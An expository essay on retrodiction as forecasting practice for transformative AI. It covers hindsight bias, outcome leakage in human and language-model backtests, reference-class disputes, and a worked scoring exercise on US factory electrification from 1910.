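A history can also leak the outcome through its choice of facts. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who accused historians of "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". The relevance ratings in Fischhoff's experiment show how historians can do this without intending to mislead. A historian who rates a fact as irrelevant will probably leave it out, so readers can't weigh it.

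It's hard to say how much a historian's account gives away about the outcome. Fischhoff took his description of the Gurkha war from a history book. Although the British won, readers who didn't know the ending gave a British victory only about one chance in three. But the passage calls the British setbacks "minor defeats", a judgement that is easier to make once the war is over. An organiser could measure the effect by giving one group the historian's summary and another group documents from the time, without telling either group the ending.

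### How much a partial leak improves the score

People usually remember an answer only in part. Often they have a vague sense that something caught on, which moves their forecast part of the way toward the truth. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out how this affects a Brier score.

Let *h* be the forecast someone would give honestly, let *Y* be the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and let *w* be the fraction of the distance from *h* to *Y* that the leak moves the forecast. The forecast becomes

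P = (1 − w)h + wY

This reduces the error from h − Y to (1 − w)(h − Y). If *b* is the honest Brier score, (h − Y)², the new score is (1 − w)²b, and the leak has lowered the score by

b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens, so that *b* is 0.49.

| Fraction leaked (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
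| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A forecaster who moves only halfway from the honest forecast to the actual outcome gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer, because the Brier score squares the error, so halving the error cuts the score to a quarter. Zhang and Stadie derived the formula for language models, but the algebra holds for any forecast that moves this way, including a person's.

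Applying the formula to Fischhoff's results suggests that hindsight bias matters more than its "small" effect size implies. The probabilities of the four outcomes had to add up to 100%, so people who didn't know the ending gave each outcome 25% on average. A rise of 10.8 points from 25% is a *w* of about 0.14, which lowers the Brier score for an event that happened by about 27%. For the students who tried to ignore the ending, the reduction would be about 23%. By comparison, the two calibrated forecasters described earlier had scores of 0.21 and 0.15, the second 29% lower than the first. Ordinary hindsight bias could therefore make someone who gives every question the same probability look almost as good as someone who can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

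Leaked knowledge of the outcome also spoils the exercise as training. A forecaster who would have scored 0.49 without the leak should learn that something was wrong with their view. If the leak lowers the score to 0.12, they get good feedback and miss that lesson.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by creating leakage on purpose. They trained two copies of a language model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that the first copy's documents stated the outcomes and the second's had them removed. The first copy had no advantage on questions for which it had seen no outcome documents. One document gave it an advantage of about 0.01 in Brier score, and 64 documents gave it an advantage of 0.063. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

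The formula fitted most of these results, but overestimated the leak on the hardest questions, where the documents moved the forecasts less than on other questions. It also assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast toward the truth. That assumption failed for the Pastcasting user who remembered events but didn't remember that they happened after the deadline.

### Separating leakage from skill

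If someone forecasts 65% and the event happens, their Brier score is 0.1225, whether they reached 65% through good judgement or would have said 30% without a half-remembered answer. Asking more questions doesn't help if the same ambiguity applies to each of them. Zhang and Stadie prove a general version of this. If a forecaster's average score on possibly leaked questions is 0.12, then based on the scores alone, their average without leaked knowledge could have been anywhere from 0.12 to 1.

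Testers usually check a language model for leakage by comparing its scores on events from before and after the end of its training data. If it does better on the earlier events, they suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison with five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's training data ended, so no answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Those models had legitimately learned more background about the period just before their training data ended, and that background became less useful as time went on.

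People's scores probably differ between periods in a similar way. A forecaster may do better on the 1990s than on the 1890s because they understand the institutions of the 1990s better, not because they remember more outcomes. So comparing someone's scores on familiar and unfamiliar cases can't prove whether leakage occurred.

Measuring leakage requires a comparison with forecasters who are known to be unaware of the outcomes. In a made-up example where lower scores are better, a test group forecasts a famous set of technology cases, whose outcomes its members may know, and an obscure set, whose outcomes they don't. It scores 0.12 on the famous cases and 0.20 on the obscure ones. A control group that knows none of the outcomes scores 0.22 and 0.24, so the famous cases were 0.02 easier even for people who didn't know the answers. The test group did 0.08 better on the famous cases than on the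 obscure ones, and the extra 0.06 is the estimate of leakage. Adding that to the test group's 0.12 gives a corrected score of 0.18 on the famous cases.

The control group doesn't have to be as skilled as the test group, because the method compares changes rather than levels. But the method assumes that, without leakage, both groups would find the famous cases easier by the same amount. This assumption can fail if the control group is too weak to use good evidence. When Zhang and Stadie compared a recent model with a much older and weaker one, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055, while a well-matched control showed no significant leakage. With suitable controls, they found clear signs of leakage in only one of the leading models they tested as forecasters, GPT-5.5.

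For obscure events, it's easy to find a control group that doesn't know the outcome, such as Fischhoff's students who read the Gurkha passage without an ending. It's much harder for electrification, because almost every adult knows it happened. Young children might not know, but they would be a weak control. Another candidate is a vintage language model, trained only on text from before the vantage date.

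A test that takes less work is to include some questions that nobody could have answered in advance. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, asked a language model to use candidates' biographies to pick the winners of US House elections decided by 2% or less. It was right 70–80% of the time, which is far too often for contests that close. An organiser of a history exercise could add twenty questions that were close to coin flips at the time, such as which of two evenly matched firms sold more machines the next year. Someone guessing would get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. A score close to chance doesn't show that a forecaster was unaware of the other outcomes, since people can remember that electric motors won without remembering which of two firms sold more.

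### What each remedy costs

**Obscure cases** are the most direct remedy. Fischhoff wanted events familiar enough for students to judge sensibly but unfamiliar enough that they wouldn't know the outcome. Little-known technologies can meet that standard, and leakage should be close to zero where hardly anyone has written about the outcome. But the organiser also needs good documents from before the vantage date and a reliable record of what happened next, and obscure cases often lack one or the other. They may also be obscure because little came of them, so using only obscure cases will produce an unrepresentative sample.

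**Disguised cases** keep the real situation but remove the names. Green and Armstrong did this with the Iraq–Syria dispute and their other conflicts. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices. The experts were right 32% of the time, against 28% for guessing, which suggests that they rarely recognised the conflicts. If everyone who recognised a conflict answered correctly and everyone else guessed, about 6% of the expert forecasts came from recognition. With only 106 forecasts, the true share could be three times as high, but recognition can't account for most of the forecasts.

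The disguise also left enough information for role-playing to work better. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes studies in which Armstrong disguised the organisations in real disputes and had people act out the two sides. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared this approach with others on eight conflicts. Role-players' decisions matched the real ones 62% of the time, against 31% for game theorists' forecasts.

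A technology is harder to disguise than a border dispute, because anyone given the facts needed for a sensible forecast will recognise it. Two neighbouring countries can become "Country A" and "Country B" without losing much that matters. But a description of the electric motor must include that it gets its power through a wire and that a factory can attach one to each tool, because those facts are why it changed factories.

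Research on company documents has found that disguising a text can fail to hide the company and can also remove useful information. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from extracts of calls with investors, and language models still identified 70% of the companies. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models predicted credit downgrades significantly worse from disguised texts than from the originals. The difference arose because the disguise had removed legitimately useful numbers and names, not because it had prevented leakage.

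If disguising a case seems feasible, the organiser should ask participants after they forecast what they thought the case was, and exclude the forecasts of those who guessed right. Asking beforehand would encourage them to guess. This check would still miss people who vaguely recognised the case but couldn't name it.

Every exercise should probably use only sources from the period, which removes later edits, later statistics and the historian's selection of facts. This doesn't affect what the forecaster remembers. Someone also has to choose the documents, and an organiser who picks the twenty most interesting articles from 1900 will pick them with the outcome in mind. It would be safer to choose by a fixed rule, such as every issue of two trade journals for the year before the vantage date. Forecasters would then have to pick out what matters from a lot of dull reading, as people forecasting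 AI do.

**Questions about details** let forecasters practise on famous transitions without already knowing the answers. An organiser could ask whether more than half of a particular town's mills had switched to electric motors by 1910. Knowing the general outcome still has some influence. Suppose a forecaster would say 30% without hindsight, but says 40% because they know that electric motors eventually replaced the alternatives. If most of the mills had switched, their Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.36. If not, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.16. These effects partly cancel out across many towns, so this leak is less serious than remembering the answers.

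Questions about details test only some of the judgements that matter. They are good practice in estimating how fast a technology will spread, which is useful because much of the disagreement about transformative AI is about timing. But they can't put forecasters in the position of someone who didn't know whether the technology would succeed at all.

### Relevance against blindness

The past transitions that seem most relevant to AI are electrification, computing and a few others that changed most of the economy, and everyone knows how they turned out. The transitions that a forecaster can still study without knowing the outcome are mostly small or local, and it's less clear that they have much to teach about transformative AI. This is the central trade-off in using retrodiction as practice, and better software can't remove it, because technologies that transform daily life become famous for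 doing so.

In Zhang and Stadie's formula, leakage is greatest when *b* and *w* are both large, meaning that the outcome surprised people and the forecaster has since heard a lot about it. A forecaster could learn the most from cases that surprised informed people at the time, but when those cases are also famous, their scores are the least trustworthy. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that telling language models to ignore what they knew closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. They suggest that this is because elections and similar events get much more coverage.

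How well an exercise must hide the outcome from forecasters depends on its purpose. If the aim is to identify good forecasters, even a *w* of 0.1 is a serious problem, because it lowers scores by about a fifth, and lowers them most for people who have read the most history. Organisers should therefore use obscure or disguised cases, with a control group if possible, and accept that they are measuring skill on smaller transitions. If the aim is only to learn how transitions unfold, forecasters can study electrification from period sources and write down alternatives to what happened, as long as nobody treats their scores as evidence of foresight.

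Detailed questions about famous transitions in unfamiliar places are probably the best compromise for scored practice. Someone who knows the history of American factories may not know when mills in a particular Italian or Japanese city gave up steam, and the question still involves a relevant technology and a transition of relevant length. Unlike the mill owners, the forecaster would know that the mills eventually gave up steam, so the scoring would have to be based on when and how fast they did.

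## Which past transitions count as comparable

Few people would object to electrification as practice for forecasting AI, but a forecaster who wants a base rate has to decide which other transitions to include. AI belongs to many groups. It is a general-purpose technology, a goal that a research field has pursued for seventy years, a kind of software, and something that enthusiasts have repeatedly expected too soon. Outcomes have differed widely between these groups, so the base rate depends on which group the forecaster picks, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Counting cases more carefully can't solve it, because every case resembles countless others in some respect, and counting doesn't show which resemblances matter.

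Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to pick more than one reference class, look at the statistics for each, and think harder if they differ. For AI, the statistics differ enormously from one class to another.

### Three choices behind a set of cases

Anyone assembling practice cases has to choose which technologies to include, when each one's clock starts, and which outcome stops it.

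The measured delay between a technology and its effects depends on the starting point and outcome chosen, as steam power shows. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that productivity gains from steam came only after 1830, according to *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the IMF's magazine. The delay to 1830 is 118 years from Newcomen's engine or 61 from Watt's patent. There is hardly any delay if the outcome is a working engine in a mine rather than productivity gains.

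Some technologies have no clear point of completion. Weather forecasts and contact lenses improved so gradually that nobody can name the year they became good. Researchers demonstrated machine translation in 1954 and expected to solve the problem within three to five years. For decades people mostly joked about the results, but then within a few years they were using them daily.

A forecaster could date the start of the AI transition to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name, or to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The choice of which outcome to measure is just as open. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use them) and adoption. They argue that each has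 its own timescale.

Even adoption can be measured in ways that give opposite answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay reports that 40% of US adults had taken up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, against 20% within three years for personal computers. They caution that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that hours of use might show AI spreading more slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay by oliviahelens, objects that the survey leaves out business use and probably misses the heaviest individual users. Both complaints are reasonable, and an organiser who hasn't chosen a measure beforehand can make AI adoption look fast or slow.

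### Rival classes for AI

**General-purpose technologies** have uses throughout the economy. Kishtainy lists steam, electricity, and information and communications technology, and thinks AI probably belongs with them. The effects of the earlier technologies took time because the sectors using them were at first too small to move the national figures, and businesses then had to reorganise, by moving workers into factories for steam or revamping production lines for electricity. Computers also seemed disappointing at first, and the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But Kishtainy reports that gains from computers were faster and larger than those from steam. If that pattern holds, AI's gains will come sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, though not necessarily with the spectacular growth that enthusiasts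 expect.

**Changes in the growth rate of the world economy** make up a much smaller and stranger class. *Economics Of The Singularity*, by the economist Robin Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, describes them. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers, some 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming rate. Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 shows that another speed-up of that size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, although Hanson's article gives a week to a month.

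Hanson also counts the doublings in each era. The hunting era had nine and the farming era seven, while the industrial era had reached ten by 2008, so by that pattern a new transition was overdue. In the era of animal brain growth, which Hanson considers more speculative, brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared. A similar count for the industrial era would put the next transition around 2075. In an earlier paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), Hanson concluded only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode of growth within a century.

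**Ambitious goals of research fields** are the most important of four reference classes in a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much research had gone into AI since 1956 and that it hadn't yet produced AGI.

In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with an unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, then after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). Multiplying together the chances of failure over the following *m* years, and subtracting from 1, gives

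P(success within m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central value for N is 300, meaning a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. With 64 years of failure by 2020 and 16 more years until 2036, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Starting with a 50% chance in the first year would give about 20%, but Davidson considers that starting point implausibly optimistic and uses the reference classes to choose a different one.

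| Davidson's class | Chance of success in the first year | Implied chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious research field | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

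Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. The last class has the best data but resembles AGI the least, and its rate comes from the period before AI began solving such problems. Counting trials from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the central estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop AI, rather than as a year, raises the central estimate to 15%, because computing power was growing so quickly.

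After weighting the versions, Davidson arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. These figures leave out everything AI systems have done since 2020, and Davidson meant them as a starting point to be updated with further evidence. In a discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader objected that a "first trial" of AGI research isn't a meaningful event and so can't have a sensible probability. The reply was that this assumption matters little because the reference classes mostly determine the result. That answers the objection to the calculation, but it means the estimate depends on which classes are chosen.

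**Heralded transformations** include the ones that never came. The most dismissive version of this class comes from a LessWrong user called taw, who grouped AI with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave the class a success rate of 0%. It would include a prediction by the American historian Henry Adams. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

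A rate of exactly zero is suspicious, though. Someone who predicted in 1800 that machines would remake society was right, but now seems like a good observer of industry rather than a prophet, and so isn't counted. Hanson proposed a fairer version in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), which no one appears to have carried out. It would collect cases in which someone predicted an event that they said was unlike anything before, then count how many happened and how long they took.

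### Counting the technologies that failed

Most lists of past transitions have the opposite fault to taw's. People compile them from histories of technologies that succeeded.

In an invented example, one year's trade journals predicted that 30 technologies would soon change industry. Eight succeeded and became famous, and six of those reached half their eventual users within twenty years. The other 22 never caught on. A forecaster who looks only at the famous eight gets a base rate for fast adoption of 6/8, or 75%, while one who uses the full list gets 6/30, or 20%. If each applies their own base rate to all 30 technologies, the first gets a Brier score of 0.46 and the second gets 0.16, where lower is better.

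Both rates are correct. The 75% is the chance that a technology spreads quickly if it succeeds. Multiplying it by the chance of success, 8/30, gives the 20%, which is the chance that a technology both succeeds and spreads quickly. Someone forecasting how fast businesses will adopt a product that already works should use a rate like the 75%. People forecasting AGI in 1956 needed the 20%, because nobody knew whether the research would succeed.

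Davidson's list of research goals is also a biased selection of successes, as Davidson acknowledges. It contains 11 achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. The optimistic estimate in the table corresponds to a 50% chance of success within 50 years of effort. The conservative estimate, which tries to correct for the bias, corresponds to a 25% chance within 100 years. The size of that correction is a guess, since the report has no matching list of goals that fields pursued but didn't achieve.

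Such a list would be hard to compile, partly because failure is often temporary, as with machine translation, which was a failure in 1970 but a success by 2020. An organiser could record where each technology stood after a fixed period, such as 30 years from when it entered the list, to avoid having to judge whether it had failed permanently. The list should be drawn from sources written at the time, for instance every invention that a particular magazine predicted would be common within a generation. Many of those inventions would now be obscure, which also limits hindsight leakage.

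### Whether the cases predict one another

A leave-one-out test checks whether a class is worth using. The researcher sets one case aside, predicts it from the rest, records the error, and repeats this for every case. If the class is worth using, these errors should be smaller than those of a forecaster who ignores it.

As an invented example, suppose four general-purpose technologies took 40, 35, 30 and 15 years to reach half their users, and many other technologies took an average of 25 years.

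| Case left out | Actual years | Average of the other three | Error | Error when predicting 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 15 |
| B | 35 | 28.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 15 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | | | 10 | 10 |

Knowing that a technology was "general-purpose" didn't help here. The label may still help predict other outcomes, such as the effect on productivity, and four cases are too few to settle much. But they do give forecasters a reason not to rely on the class average.

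Hanson's figures allow a crude version of the test. Predicting the industrial speed-up (60 times) from the farming one (250 times), or the reverse, is off by a factor of about four, which is far better than predicting no change. But Hanson chose these cases because growth had jumped, so they can indicate how large another jump might be but not whether one will happen.

The pattern is less impressive at predicting timing. The eras of brains, hunting and farming lasted 16, 9 and 7 doublings. Predicting each from the average of the other two gives errors of 8, 2.5 and 5.5 doublings. The average error is 5.3 doublings, or about 80 years at the current 15 years per doubling. Hanson's "overdue" transition could also be a failed prediction, since the pattern implied a change after seven to nine doublings and none came.

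These tests treat the cases as separate pieces of evidence, which technology transitions seldom are. Computers run on electricity, and early power stations ran on steam. If every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, then *n* cases are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when a forecaster averages them. With a correlation of 0.5, three transitions are worth 1.5 independent cases, and thirty are worth just 1.9. Adding local variations on electrification to a practice set will therefore give forecasters more scores without giving them much more evidence about transitions in general.

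The dependence also runs in one direction. Electricity made computing possible, so using computing to "predict" electrification gives the forecaster information that no one had at the time. A stricter test would predict electricity from steam alone, then computing from steam and electricity. Based on Kishtainy's account, this test would have predicted the productivity gains from computers too late, because each new technology could use what the earlier ones had left in place. An average over past cases misses this trend towards shorter delays. The trend probably matters for AI too, since AI starts with power grids, data centres and billions of connected devices, but three cases are too few to show how much.

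### The dispute over outside views

Forecasters call an estimate from a reference class an "outside view", and an estimate from the details of the case an "inside view". Much of the evidence for outside views comes from everyday planning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes some of it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had also finished similar tasks one day before the deadline, so they would have predicted better by using that record and ignoring their plans.

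Yudkowsky and Hanson have argued since at least 2005 over whether this evidence supports outside views of AI. In the 2005 exchange, as quoted in Hanson's message, Yudkowsky held that no past event is similar enough to the arrival of AI to serve as a comparison. He argued that an outside view needs nearly independent cases drawn from the same distribution, such as essays by the same student. Otherwise, people can choose a reference class that gives the answer they already have in mind. To illustrate an arbitrary choice, he asked why Hanson didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N.

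Hanson replied that statistical methods work on any set of cases, though some models work better than others. He added that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement. People also tend to regard their own problem as unique when useful comparisons exist, so Hanson distrusts claims that AI has none.

Yudkowsky later named the resulting stalemate "reference class tennis". Hanson can group AI with farming and industry, and taw can group it with failed prophecies. Yudkowsky could group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, where predicting that past trends would continue would have been badly wrong. Whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to say afterwards that the right comparison was obvious. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

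In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the argument with one projection and said the two views differ in degree. Both rely on abstractions, and Hanson wanted to compare the past reliability of those abstractions, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

Yudkowsky is right that the evidence from student essays doesn't apply to classes of two or three transitions. Essays by one student would easily pass a leave-one-out test, while Hanson's eras barely pass on timing. But this doesn't make causal reasoning more reliable. Nobody has a long series of scored forecasts from theories of self-improving machines, but forecasters can at least test a reference class on the past.

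*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) proposes that forecasters keep using reference classes but stop using the term "outside view". The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people had come to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and several other habits. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all, and that the rest relied on that method's good reputation. Under the proposal, a comparison with a few loosely similar events would be called an "analogy", which is what most historical arguments about AI are.

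One reviewer of the post thought a permanent ban went too far and that asking people what they meant would be enough. Another still found the two labels useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo's specific terms are probably better for someone running a retrodiction exercise, because others can repeat and score a method like "I averaged these five adoption times."

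Fisher and Severini doubt that any such method can settle whether AI will transform society. They argue that people disagree about this because they hold different beliefs about history, such as how far back to look and whether progress is exponential, and that these beliefs can't be scientifically proved. One of their examples is the long disagreement between the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth in the historical record, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off.

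The two curves are hard to distinguish early on. A standard S-curve with ceiling K follows

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where *r* sets the speed and *t₀* is the midpoint. Well before the midpoint this is almost the same as the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)). When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is at 11.1%, and ordinary noise in historical data can easily hide the difference. So early data says little about where growth will stop. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that it is now about 92% in the United States and still rising.

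That example also counts against their more pessimistic conclusion. Modis presented the forecast as notional, but it included a specific number that was wrong. Although no one can prove a philosophy of history, people can check whether forecasters who hold it do better than others on questions like this one.

### Whether AI will spread as electricity did

The most prominent current argument about reference classes is between people who expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies and people who expect it to break with that pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor take the first view. They call AI "normal" in a sense that also covers electricity, and expect it to have transformative effects over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they say the causal chain between better AI and its effects on society is long, because benefits and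 risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They think this would remain true even if AI systems improved themselves.

Narayanan (2026) was slightly more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

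Historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a roundtable in November that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). This is evidence about chatbots and similar products so far, but people who expect a break from past transitions mostly expect it from much more capable systems.

One critic of the comparison with personal computers, oliviahelens, argues that AI is more like social media, search engines or smartphones, and that these three took off in years rather than decades. This is a good argument about adoption, since a chatbot also runs on equipment people already own. It is weaker on economic effects, because all three spread during a period that Kishtainy describes as one of sluggish growth.

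The other criticism is that AI could differ from every earlier technology in what it replaces. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the whole disagreement to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. Past machines took over some tasks and created new ones that people did better, such as engineering and operating telephones. If AI could also do all the new tasks, the history of employment after steam and electricity would be a poor guide.

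Kishtainy doubts that this possibility would make the comparisons useless. Much of the economy is physical, and the economist William Nordhaus devised tests for an approaching economic singularity and found most of the conditions far from met. His findings are evidence against unlimited growth soon, but they don't show that growth will stay within the range of past transitions, since an economy could grow several times faster than today's without meeting his conditions.

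The two sides could agree on the facts about electricity and still disagree about how long AI adoption will take. Electrification was slow partly because people had to redesign factories, train workers and raise money, and electric motors couldn't do any of that work. AI may be able to do some of the redesigning and training. If it does, the delay should shrink, and forecasts based on earlier technologies will overstate it. If the delay comes mainly from regulation, physical construction and people's reluctance to hand over decisions, better AI will shorten it much less. Forecasters can look for evidence now by checking whether firms that use AI to reorganise their work finish sooner than firms that don't.

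Until such evidence accumulates, the choice of class can matter more than any estimate within a class. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to some large economic change by 2040 if AI follows the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, and 70% if it doesn't. If the forecaster is 60% confident that AI will follow the pattern, the overall forecast is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70%, or 40%. At 80% confidence, it is 30%. Raising the 20% estimate to 25% would add only three or four points to the forecast.

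## A worked exercise on electrification and computing

The spread of electric motors through American factories can illustrate a complete exercise, from posing the first question to testing whether the lesson holds for computers. It isn't a blind test, because the outcome is so well known.

### The question

The vantage date is 1910, and the forecaster receives the figures below on the power that drove machinery in US factories. Devine (1982) compiled them in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* from a 1964 dissertation by Richard DuBoff. "Direct drive" means steam engines, water wheels and other engines that turned machinery through shafts and belts.

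| Year | Total (million horsepower) | Direct drive | Electric motors | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 24.7% |

The forecaster then estimates the electric share in 1919 and in 1929. Each estimate comes with a 90% interval, a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer. The organiser has to specify in advance that motors count whether the factory bought or generated its electricity, and that the share refers to the capacity of the machines, not the power they used.

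Some of DuBoff's figures are later estimates, so a strict organiser would use the original census tables and move the vantage date to their publication date.

The forecaster should also read what engineers wrote at the time. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) quotes many of them, including G. S. Dunn, who was confident in 1904 that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. Reading whole issues of the trade journals Devine used, such as *Power* and *Electrical World*, would be safer than relying on the quotations he selected.

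### A baseline to beat

A simple baseline is a logistic curve, the S-curve described earlier, with a ceiling of 100%. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning electric horsepower divided by direct-drive horsepower, because a logistic curve multiplies the odds by the same factor every decade. The odds were 0.051 in 1899 and 0.328 in 1909, a 6.47-fold increase. Projecting that forward gives

1919: 0.328 × 6.47 = 2.12, a share of 2.12/3.12 = 68%

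1929: 2.12 × 6.47 = 13.7, a share of 13.7/14.7 = 93%

A curve fitted to two data points passes through both exactly, so it leaves no errors from which to calculate an interval. But the same type of curve fitted to 1889 and 1899 would have projected 48% for 1909, 24 percentage points too high. The organiser can allow the same error either way, which gives 44% to 92% for 1919 and 69% to 100% for 1929. One past error is weak evidence for a 90% interval, but it lets the organiser calculate one without looking at the answers.

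The actual shares were 53.1% and 78.4%. Both were inside the baseline's intervals and about 15 points below its central projections.

The curve overshot because the odds did not grow at a constant rate. They rose 18-fold in the 1890s, 6.5-fold in the 1900s, 3.5-fold in the 1910s, and 3.2-fold in the 1920s. A forecaster in 1910 could already have seen the first drop. By assuming that the logarithm of the growth factor would keep shrinking in the same proportion each decade, the forecaster would have projected 52% for 1919 and 70% for 1929, much closer to the actual figures. This method would need a test on another country or technology before it could be called the better baseline.

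### Scoring a forecaster

A hypothetical forecaster estimates 47% for 1919, with an interval of 37% to 57%, and 65% for 1929, with an interval of 55% to 75%. The usual proper scoring rule for a 90% interval adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better, so the rule rewards narrow intervals but heavily penalises those that miss the outcome.

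| | Baseline | Forecaster | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 68% (44–92%) | 47% (37–57%) | 53.1% |
| 1929 | 93% (69–100%) | 65% (55–75%) | 78.4% |
| Average error of central estimate | 15 points | 10 points | |
| Average interval score | 39.5 | 54 | |

The forecaster's central estimates were better than the baseline's, but the intervals scored worse. For 1919, the interval contained the answer, so its score was its width, 20. For 1929, the answer was 3.4 points above the interval, so the score was 20 + 20 × 3.4 = 88.

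### The debrief

One in ten 90% intervals should miss, so the 1929 result could be bad luck. To find out, the organiser needs the assumptions behind the forecast, which the forecaster should write down before seeing the outcome. In this example, the forecaster assumed that total horsepower would keep growing 1.88-fold per decade, as it had since 1899, and that direct drive would keep gaining 4.6 million horsepower per decade, because owners don't scrap working engines and were still buying new ones.

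| Million horsepower | 1919 assumed | 1919 actual | 1929 assumed | 1929 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 35.0 | 29.4 | 65.9 | 43.2 |
| Direct drive | 18.6 | 13.8 | 23.2 | 9.3 |

Both assumptions were too high, and the errors partly cancelled. With the true totals and the same assumption about direct drive, the forecasts would have been 37% for 1919 and 46% for 1929, further from the truth in both years. When better information makes a forecast worse, the model is probably wrong. So luck helped the 1919 forecast, and the 1929 miss probably came from the model rather than from chance.

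The next step is to find which part of the model failed. Direct drive barely changed between 1909 and 1919, from 14.0 to 13.8 million horsepower. The forecaster correctly expected owners as a group to keep about as much engine power as they had, but wrongly expected them to add more. A corrected model, which holds direct drive at its 1909 level and uses the actual total horsepower, gives an electric share of 52% for 1919, almost exactly right. For 1929 it gives 68%, still ten points too low, because factories removed a third of their direct drive in the 1920s.

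The forecaster should also ask how much of this someone could have known in 1910. Steam engines had gained 4 million horsepower in the previous decade, so it wasn't foolish to expect more growth. But Devine reports that by 1904 most observers expected separate motors to take over nearly all large tools eventually, and that in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began offering to lend manufacturers motors and install them free. These were reasons for a wider interval with a higher upper bound. Nobody could reasonably have forecast the First World War's effects on industry or the investment boom of the 1920s, so the forecaster shouldn't draw lessons from missing those.

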